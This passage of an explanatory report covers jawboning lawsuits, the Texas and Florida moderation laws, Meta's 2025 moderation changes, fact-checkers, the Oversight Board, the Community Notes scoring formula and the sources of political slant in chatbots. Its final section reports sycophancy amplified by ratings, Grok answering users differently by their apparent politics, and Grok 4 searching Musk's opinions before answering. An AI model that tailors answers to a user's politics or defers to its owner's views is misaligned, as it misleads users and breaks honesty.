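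A month later the State Department settled a second case, in which two conservative outlets, the *Daily Wire* and the *Federalist*, had accused it of backing firms that rated them unreliable. This decree is broader and bars the department until January 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. No court had ruled on whether the department was responsible for the ratings.

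### The Trump administration's demands

In October 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced that Facebook had removed a large group after "outreach" from the Justice Department. Kassandra Rosado had created the group, "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", in January 2025. Its members posted sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Apple had earlier removed Eyes Up, an app for posting videos of ICE operations. Officials said that such tools endangered agents, and Meta, Facebook's owner, said the group had broken its rules on coordinated harm.

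Rosado and the app's maker sued Bondi and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, in February 2026. The makers of a similar app, ICEBlock, had already sued in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) reported that Judge Jorge Alonso ruled on 17 April that the government had probably violated the First Amendment in Rosado's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* bars officials from even demanding, formally or informally, that Facebook suppress the group.

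In June the government was still fighting the case and asked the judge to dismiss it, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Judge* (2026). On 12 November it agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*. FIRE represented the plaintiffs, so its headline is partisan. But the agreement carries more weight than the *Murthy* decree because a judge had already examined the evidence and sided with the plaintiffs, and the losing officials had strong political reasons to resist.

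Both administrations did things that could count as coercion under the *Vullo* test. The attorney general runs the department that prosecutes federal crimes, she made specific demands, and the companies complied. Her public announcement also provided the evidence of causation that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. The Biden White House had less direct power to carry out its threats, since changing Section 230 or antitrust law requires Congress, and Facebook refused some of its requests. Still, officials mentioned consequences in the same months that they demanded removals, and Zuckerberg says the company changed its enforcement afterwards. A court could reasonably have found parts of that campaign coercive. The case against CISA is much weaker, because it usually told platforms that they would face no consequences for refusing.

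The two episodes also differ in scale. Bondi's demands concerned a few named tools for reporting on the government itself, the kind of speech the First Amendment most clearly protects. The White House campaign potentially reached millions of users. It concerned false or misleading health claims, along with jokes and accurate posts that officials thought discouraged vaccination.

### Executive orders

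A president can also pressure platforms through federal agencies. In May 2020, Trump signed an executive order two days after Twitter added fact-checking links to his tweets about postal voting. The order sought a narrower reading of Section 230 from the Federal Communications Commission and told agencies to review their advertising on social media. The commission never completed a rule, and Biden revoked the order a year later.

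On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", that barred officials from helping to suppress Americans' lawful speech and required an investigation of the previous administration. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the order's condemnation of censorship with the administration's later demands over ICE. Officials probably violated the order by making those demands.

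In 2025 the State Department also announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or disinformation research, according to Masnick's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026). A federal judge temporarily blocked the policy in July 2026, finding that a coalition of researchers would probably show that it targeted people for their views and work, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. Such a policy could discourage people from taking moderation jobs even if no official contacts a platform.

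### The Texas and Florida laws

In 2021 two Republican-led states, Florida and Texas, tried to require neutrality by law. According to FIRE, Florida's law stopped large platforms from moderating posts by or about political candidates and from censoring, banning or hiding "journalistic enterprises". FIRE says Texas's law prohibited any moderation based on viewpoint. Florida also set fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office. Both states required platforms to explain their decisions to affected users.

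The laws reflect different ideas of fairness. Florida's law protected certain speakers whatever they said, much like Facebook's exemption for politicians. Texas's law protected every user, but only against decisions based on viewpoint. A platform could still remove all posts about vaccines, but it could not remove only those that opposed them. People disagree about whether a ban on claims that vaccines cause autism would break such a rule, because some see the ban as a factual standard and others see it as viewpoint discrimination.

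An appeals court blocked the main parts of Florida's law, reasoning that the First Amendment protects private companies from the government. A different appeals court upheld the Texas law, holding that moderation is conduct, not speech. The Supreme Court decided both cases together in July 2024 as *Moody v. NetChoice*.

A majority of the justices, in an opinion by Elena Kagan, concluded that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to include in their main feeds, leave out or label. A state may not override those choices just because it wants a better balance of opinions. This is the strongest legal obstacle to requiring platforms to be neutral, and it protects biased platforms as much as neutral ones.

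But the Court did not strike down either law. The industry had challenged the laws in all their applications, and the lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds. The justices sent both cases back for those courts to decide what else the laws covered, such as private messaging, and whether the duty to explain decisions was too burdensome. They also did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. Engagement ranking, the platform feature with the best evidence of a political tilt, comes close to that description, so its legal protection is the least certain.

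### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its 2025 inquiry into "tech censorship" by inviting public comments. According to Jackson, the FTC's request suggested that companies use unpredictable internal procedures and offer little explanation or chance to appeal.

Those complaints fit consumer protection law better than a demand for political balance would. If a platform promises to apply its rules evenly and doesn't, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive without deciding what a fair feed looks like. But it would need evidence of unequal treatment, and a call for comments mostly attracts people who believe a platform has wronged them. Some critics also feared a partisan effort to control moderation, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already compared moderation to censorship.

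The commission has also applied pressure indirectly. In June 2025 it let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on condition that they did not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. A merger review gives a regulator far more leverage than a hearing does, because the company needs a decision by a certain date. That leverage also matters under the *Vullo* test, because a regulator that can sue a company or block its deals has less need to spell out a threat.

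### Trump's lawsuits over his suspensions

In July 2021 Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for suspending him. All three eventually paid:

| Company | Date of settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million |
| X | February 2025 | about $10 million |
| YouTube | September 2025 | $24.5 million |

Meta directed $22 million of its payment to Trump's presidential library, and $22 million of YouTube's payment went towards a new White House ballroom.

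The claims were weak. Trump mainly argued that the companies had violated the First Amendment, which does not bind private companies unless the government is responsible for what they do. Trump was president when they suspended him, so he had to point mostly to pressure from Democrats in Congress. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in May 2022, finding that the politicians' remarks did not make the government responsible for Twitter's decision. Trump appealed, and the other two cases stalled. *Moody* then further strengthened the companies' position.

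Companies often settle weak cases to save legal costs, and $25 million was about 80 minutes of Meta's revenue in 2024. But these companies had defended the suits for more than three years and were winning. They settled after the plaintiff became president, with authority over agencies that were suing Meta and Google under antitrust law. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump raised the lawsuit with Zuckerberg over dinner in November 2024. X's case differs slightly because Musk was by then working for Trump. The payments are good evidence that the companies wanted better relations with the president, but they do little to show that the suspensions were unlawful.

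### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before the inauguration, Zuckerberg announced a broad loosening of Meta's moderation. Meta showed users more political content, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and changed how it enforced its rules. It also removed several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. Its new rule on hateful conduct allowed users to call people mentally ill because they were gay or transgender.

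Meta had been using software to search for violations of every kind. It now limited these searches mainly to serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and would usually wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It also raised the confidence threshold its software had to meet before removing a post.

Meta said it changed its approach because it was making too many moderation mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its newly promoted head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten removals may have been errors. Zuckerberg added that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech.

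In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. *Wired* calculated that total removals worldwide had fallen by about a third. Removing a third fewer posts at random would have cut mistakes by only about a third, so the larger drop suggests that Meta became more accurate. The comparison is rough, though, because the figure for mistakes covers only the United States, while the figure for removals is worldwide and includes huge amounts of spam.

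Harmful material became slightly more common on Facebook. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both rises partly to a surge of such posts in March, and the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

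These percentages are small, but they count only posts that break Meta's current rules. They can't show what happened when Meta relaxed those rules, which is what many critics cared about most. For example, a post that calls gay people mentally ill broke the rules in December but not in February, so in February it could stay on Facebook without counting as a violation.

Outsiders have had trouble filling that gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted that the changes could leave 277 million more harmful posts online each year, but it extrapolated from Meta's earlier enforcement figures and assumed that Meta would stop looking for most lesser violations. Three other campaign groups, UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, surveyed about 7,000 users in 86 countries. One in six reported experiencing gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, and most felt less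 safe expressing themselves. But the people the groups recruited were probably already worried, and the groups had no matching survey from before January. A better test would apply the same definition of hate speech to random samples of posts from before and after the changes.

### Why Meta loosened its rules

Over-enforcement was a real problem, but it explains only part of what Meta changed. Human Rights Watch and BSR had documented wrongful removals for years, and Meta's own figures suggest that the changes reduced them. Meta began requiring more confidence before removing a post, which corrects mistakes, but it also permitted some insults that its rules used to forbid, which is a change to the rules themselves. The best-documented mistakes concerned posts about Palestinians, many of which Meta removed under its policy on dangerous organisations. That policy was an obvious place to start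 if the main aim was to reduce mistakes, yet terrorism was one of the areas in which Meta kept searching automatically.

Cost explains even less. Meta presumably saved money by paying fewer outside fact-checkers and reviewing fewer posts, but it had spent about $100 million on fact-checking programmes over several years, a trivial amount for a company of its size. Saving money also doesn't explain why Meta rewrote its rule on hateful conduct.

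Zuckerberg's convictions are harder to dismiss. He gave a long speech defending free expression in 2019, and in 2020 he left up Trump's posts about mail-in voting and looting although his own civil rights auditors objected. He sent the letter to Jordan in August 2024, before anyone knew who would win the election. However, he also ran the company when it tightened its COVID-19 rules and banned Trump. It is hard to tell from outside whether he held steady convictions and gave way under pressure in 2021, or adapts to whoever holds power.

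The timing suggests that Meta was responding to political pressure. Within about two months of the election, Zuckerberg had dined with Trump, Meta had given $1 million to the inauguration fund, and Kaplan, a Republican, had taken charge of its relations with governments. In a book published in 2024, Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he interfered in that year's election. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably." His opinion doesn't prove Zuckerberg's motives, and a company following public opinion might also have waited for an election result. If Meta hoped to avoid a trial in the FTC's antitrust suit, it didn't succeed. The trial began in April 2025, and Meta won the case that November.

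The dispute over ICE helps show whether Meta loosened moderation out of conviction or under political pressure. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should not compromise its standards because of pressure from an administration "in either direction", and AP reported that he vowed to push back if it happened again. Fourteen months later the Justice Department contacted Facebook about Rosado's group, and Facebook disabled it. Meta may have believed that the group broke its rules. But if it had loosened moderation out of principle, this was a good opportunity to resist, and it didn't. Political pressure is therefore the most likely explanation for when Meta loosened moderation and how far it went, even if Zuckerberg was glad to do it. Dated planning documents would be better evidence. If they showed that Meta's staff drafted the new rule on hateful conduct before November 2024, for example,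 the election result could not have prompted it.

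## Handing the decision to fact-checkers, an outside board or users

A company that judges political posts itself is blamed for each judgement, so it has a reason to let others decide. Meta has tried professional fact-checkers, a board of experts and, most recently, its own users. Carozza and Nossel write that Meta "wanted out of the hotseat" when it created the Oversight Board, after admitting that people had used its platforms to incite violence in Myanmar. But Meta still decides which posts these outsiders may judge and what happens to a post once they have judged it, and critics can hold it responsible for both.

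### Professional fact-checkers

In December 2016 Facebook announced that outside organisations would check posts, after critics accused it of letting false stories spread during the presidential election. It began paying them in 2017. To qualify, an organisation needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network, which belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit. The network requires its members to be non-partisan and to disclose their sources, funding and methods. Facebook's software and users flagged suspicious posts, and the organisations chose which ones to check.

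According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), when a fact-checking partner rates a post false, altered or partly false, Meta attaches a notice and tells the person who posted it. Meta may also show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement. The person can appeal. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, pointed out in its submission *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) that fact-checkers never removed posts or punished accounts themselves. Facebook decided how to punish repeat offenders, and its staff reportedly protected conservative pages at this stage.

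Meta's fact-checking partners may not rate opinions or politicians' own speech. Facebook's civil rights auditors complained about the exemption for politicians, which kept Meta out of some arguments with elected officials but left many of the most influential speakers unchecked.

Warning labels change what people believe, at least in experiments. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Participants saw labels on most of the false headlines, which doesn't happen in a real feed.

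Professional fact-checks also arrive late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a finding that during the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check came out four days after the misleading story first appeared. Once a fact-checking partner has rated a claim, however, software can label copies of it immediately. This is probably how Meta applied fact-checking labels to more than 49 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) takes that figure from the company's own reports.

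When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "too politically biased", and Joel Kaplan said their biases showed in what they chose to check. Neither gave figures. About 70% of Republicans already thought fact-checkers favoured one side, according to a survey cited in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022).

A 2019 case supports the critics. Science Feedback, one of Facebook's partners, rated as false an anti-abortion campaigner's claim that abortion is never medically necessary. Two doctors who helped review the evidence held positions in groups that support abortion rights. Republican senators complained, and the fact-checking network found that Science Feedback should have told readers about the doctors' affiliations. Liberals had complained about a partner too. In 2018 the liberal outlet *ThinkProgress*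 accused Facebook of letting a political opponent censor it after the *Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine that was then a partner, rated as false a *ThinkProgress* headline about Brett Kavanaugh's views on abortion rights.

Facebook's choice of fact-checking partners does not look partisan. In January 2025 they included Check Your Fact, which belongs to the conservative *Daily Caller*, and the conservative magazine *The Dispatch*. It is unclear whether the partners were biased in which posts they checked. Research that finds equal checking of both parties in Congress can't settle this, because the programme exempted politicians. A proper test would compare the posts that partners checked with similar posts they passed over. Meta could have run that test before ending the programme, but it published no such comparison.

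### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Its members include former judges, politicians, journalists and academics from many countries, and Meta funds it through a trust so that the company can't simply withdraw the money after an unwelcome ruling. Users can appeal to the Board once Meta has rejected their complaint, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board chooses a small number of these cases to review. Meta must follow its ruling on a particular post or account unless doing so would break the law. Meta can reject the Board's recommendations about general policy, but has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

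The Board's best-known case was Donald Trump's suspension. Facebook suspended him indefinitely on 7 January 2021 over two posts he wrote during the attack on the Capitol, and two weeks later asked the Board whether the suspension was right. On 5 May the Board upheld it because the posts had praised people engaged in violence. But the Board objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty from its rules. It accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities by applying a vague punishment and then asking the Board to resolve the case.

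Facebook had therefore funded an independent board that handed much of the decision back to it. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures who encourage unrest. This improved the procedure, because the next politician in Trump's position could know the penalties in advance. But using the board did little to shift the blame away from Facebook. Trump's statement on the day of the ruling attacked Facebook, Twitter and Google.

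The case also showed how much the Board depends on Meta for information. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including whether the news feed had made Trump's posts more visible and whether politicians had contacted the company about suspending him. These two questions concerned ranking and government pressure, two of the main subjects in the wider dispute over bias.

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to, though not necessarily adopted, 326 of the Board's recommendations, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* noted that Meta did not consult the Board before it loosened moderation in January 2025. Meta later asked the Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes, its replacement for fact-checking, but not whether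 replacing fact-checkers was a good idea.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised against introducing Community Notes in countries with protracted conflicts, large disinformation networks or repressive governments, at least until Meta could show that its safeguards worked. It asked for a report every six months on how Meta was choosing countries. Meta agreed in June to implement this "in part", according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*. In September Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua. The Oversight Board (2026) replied that some of these countries had the risks it had described, and that it was still waiting for the first report.

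Just Security published an argument that the Oversight Board serves as a meaningful check on platform power. That seems right for individual cases, where Meta must follow the Board's rulings. On the largest decisions, Meta can choose not to consult the Board or can ask it a narrower question, and the Board cannot compel it to do otherwise.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. With a majority vote, the larger political side would decide the outcome.

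The algorithm, which Wojcik and colleagues designed at Twitter, predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how much more generous this rater is than others.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint, each a positive or negative number. Their product raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.
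- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, meaning the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint do not explain.

The software's only input is who gave which rating, with no labels for who is liberal or conservative. It searches for the values of all these terms that best reproduce the ratings. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, it finds whatever division best accounts for the way people disagree. It then scores the note by i_n alone. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and marks it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

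Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0), and raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The first camp rates note A at 1.0 and the second rates it at 0. The model has to satisfy two equations:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1.0

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1.0, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5, and the note fails. Both camps rate note B at 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and that note passes.

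Note B would also win an ordinary vote here, because its average is higher. The advantage over ordinary voting is clearer when most raters come from one camp. If 90 people from the first camp and 10 from the second rate note A, its average rises to 0.9, above note B's 0.8. But the same two equations still hold, so i_n is still 0.2 and note A still fails, which means that recruiting more supporters from one side doesn't help.

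The real system adds regularisation, which penalises large values so that the model doesn't read too much into a few ratings. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the viewpoints, which pushes the model to explain approval by shared viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings that pull its score towards zero. With k real ratings, the score becomes:

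i_n = (average unexplained approval) × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Note B has an average unexplained approval of 0.5, so it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Oddly, a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score under this formula, because it adds less approval than the threshold requires.

X also requires a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and +0.5, a test note A would also fail, and helpful ratings to outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and its filters removed about half of all raters. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note can appear or disappear until its status locks two weeks after it is written.

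X still describes each viewpoint with a single number, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). This works best where one division dominates politics. The Oversight Board warned that in a country divided by religion, language and caste, two large groups that disagree about most things might both dislike a minority and approve a misleading note about it. An expert told the Board that the algorithm's scores could even be based on a division over a football star, if that best explained the ratings.

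### What studies of notes have found

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in April 2022 to test whether the chosen notes informed people. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans. In an earlier survey, bridging had raised the notes' perceived helpfulness over simpler selection methods by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats, so it reduced the partisan gap but did not close it.

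The same team then randomly showed or hid notes during ordinary use of Twitter. People who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises later studies by outside researchers, which found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. It also cites a study that rated 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines as entirely accurate.

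These benefits come late and reach few posts. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The Oversight Board cites another analysis, which found an average of 65.7 hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours, according to comments that the Oversight Board (2025) published. A few very slow notes pull an average up, which may explain part of the difference. Some research suggests that a post has already had about 80% of its engagement when its note appears. If the note then cuts the remaining engagement by 46%, total engagement falls by only about 9%.

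Many notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met X's other main requirements and found that a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they had. Among the older notes in that group, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Other notes fail because one side rejects them. The Board cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Simulations also suggest that 5–20% of raters could block chosen notes by coordinating, so a system designed to stop one side from imposing notes can still let a minority block them.

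AI has made notes much easier to write. X opened note-writing to AI programs in September 2025, and Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% a year later. Some of this growth may come from a second scoring model, introduced in late 2025, that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings. In June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's own team produced 52% of the notes shown on the platform, though human volunteers still rate every note.

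AI-written notes seem to be about as good as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters found 13% of the notes by an outside team's AI writer helpful, against 18% for humans. But the AI's notes were posted later and so collected fewer ratings, and raters marked only 1.1% of them unhelpful, against 4.1% for humans. X trains its own AI writer on past ratings and uses software to predict which posts will earn a successful note. Users still make the final decision, but the company now has considerable influence over which posts they decide about, and people who distrust Elon Musk may look for bias there.

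### Meta's version

Meta built its notes on X's published algorithm and began testing them in the United States in March 2025. The company said it expected the notes to be "less biased" than the fact-checkers, in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta's current rules, *Community Notes*, make politicians' posts eligible for notes, which closes the largest gap in the old programme. But a note carries no penalty, so Meta shows the post to as many people as before. Meta also told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to let AI programs submit notes.

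The system started slowly. In September 2025 Meta said that contributors had written about 15,000 notes and that 6% of them, or roughly 900, had been published. A year later it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026. Mündges contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million fact-checking labels in the European Union, but this exaggerates the difference in human effort because the labels include automatic copies. Under Meta's current rules, contributors can approve a note for nearly identical posts within the same app, although Mündges writes that each copy of a post needs its own note.

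Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under fact-checking, but they are mostly different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked in the United States since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. AFP's choices are not a neutral sample of falsehoods, but these are the kinds of claims people usually have in mind when they worry about misinformation.

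Meta plans to phase out fact-checking in the 16 Latin American countries if the tests go well. It has not said what results would count as success.

### What each arrangement gains and gives up

Fact-checkers offer the widest coverage because software can copy one verdict to thousands of posts. But they are slow to reach the first verdict, and many conservatives don't trust them. The Oversight Board earns trust by publishing its reasons and sometimes ruling against the company that pays for it. However, it took about four months each to decide Trump's case and to advise on community notes, and it hears a tiny fraction of disputes, so it is better suited to correcting rules than to moderating everyday posts.

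Community Notes has the best claim to political trust because neither side can publish a note alone. Renault and colleagues found that Republican posts still receive more approved notes than Democratic ones, but this is harder to blame on bias when raters from both sides agreed on the notes. Requiring agreement also leaves many of the most divisive claims without a published note. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue suggests that this may be unavoidable, because showing notes more often could erode the trust that comes from requiring agreement. AI developers would face a similar choice between trust and coverage if they judged a chatbot's answers by whether both sides approved of them.

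Meta could keep both professional fact-checking and Community Notes, as the Oversight Board recommends. Notes often cite professional fact-checks, so cutting the fact-checkers' funding may leave volunteers with fewer to cite. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network has proposed a "fast lane" that would publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. This would make notes quicker and more common, but someone would have to decide who gets certified, and conservatives who objected to Meta's choice of fact-checkers would have the same objection.

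## Where a model's political slant comes from, and what tuning changes

Meta can refer a disputed post to outside reviewers, but a developer accused of bias first has to work out what produced the model's answer. Slant can come from the training text, the ratings and written principles used in post-training, the system prompt, or any web pages the chatbot looks up before it replies.

### Training text

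When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it blamed the left lean of leading models on "the types of training data available on the internet" (quoted in Gizmodo). Meta did not disclose its own data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested this explanation on three models whose training text is public: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four collections of text and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% were neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios ranging from 1.66 to 2.55.

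A developer can end up with this mixture just by collecting what people have published. Heavier filtering changed the text's overall slant little. The true imbalance may be larger, because the sorting models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles when the researchers checked them against human labels.

The researchers also asked the models about 239 policy statements, in many wordings, and compared the answers with the training text on eight issues such as migration and welfare. They scored the text on each issue like this:

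stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

A collection with 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against would score 0.5. The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training text was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This high correlation is based on eight issues per model. The four collections also resembled each other even more closely (0.96), so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's training text almost as well as its own. To show that the text causes the slant, someone would have to train the same model on a different political mixture and see whether its answers changed.

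Governments may influence training text too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models from five developers were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. Laws that stop people publishing criticism leave less of it for models to learn from, which could produce this result without any decision by a developer. The Board left open whether design choices were responsible.

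### Ratings and written principles

In post-training, people or other models compare answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

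The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the rewards count. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a question 60% of the time and a right-leaning answer 40% of the time. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the split stays at 60 to 40, so neutral ratings would preserve a slant from the training text. If the left-leaning answer scores half a point higher and β is 2, the split becomes 80 to 20.

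Real reward models do have such preferences. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open-source reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than paired right-leaning ones. This could come from the raters' politics or from the language model on which the reward model is built. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Neither word is partisan, but the same raters can evidently produce models with different values.

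*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that raters may also prefer answers that agree with the view in the question. Training can therefore teach a model to lean left for one user and right for another. The user's apparent politics can also affect whether a model answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with simulated users who asked about abortion. In July 2026, Grok 4.3 answered strongly liberal users 29% of the time, but undecided users only 7% of the time.

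Post-training can also hide a lean without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The earlier version completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The later version gave neutral descriptions or summarised both sides. Tam then measured the model's internal activity along a direction that separates Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. Post-training had narrowed the range of scores to less than a quarter of its earlier width, but the direction remained. Tam's earlier work had shown that shifting the model's activity along this direction made its text more partisan. Tam identified the direction in the later version, so the earlier version's scores are harder to interpret.

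*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found a similar change in three model families. Neutral answers made up at most 5% of responses before instruction tuning and 11% to 22% afterwards.

Developers also train models to follow written principles, typically to be helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these principles overlap with left-wing values, so a model that follows them will lean left even if nobody mentions politics. The argument is strongest for "harmless", because somebody has to decide whether, for example, a joke about immigrants counts as harm. But conservatives also want to prevent harm, and often disagree with the left about what causes it. The slant may therefore come from how a company applies the principle, which it could change. A written rule of neutrality doesn't guarantee neutral answers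 either. ChatGPT refused to write poems praising Trump even though OpenAI had already told its reviewers not to favour any political group.

### The system prompt and web searches

A model may do things that its system prompt never mentions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) includes a version of Grok 4's prompt that let the model disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Yet according to The Decoder, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, without being instructed to. The programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later said it had stopped these searches.

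Web searches can also introduce slant from the pages they return. In September 2026 two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in Politico magazine on chatbots' use of "pink slime" sites, which are partisan but pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their results. NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about candidates and issues that 12 such sites, six from each side, had covered. The chatbots cited a pink slime site in 48.2% of answers, with rates ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan.

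Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggested that this might be because the progressive sites publish far more often, in which case the gap would not come from unequal treatment. The combined figure of 48.2% doesn't apply to political questions in general, since NewsGuard based its questions on stories that these sites had run.

Chatbots may be no worse than ordinary search in this respect. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, and failed less often on false narratives. In a Forum AI study reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources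 90% of the time. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

### Gemini's false pictures

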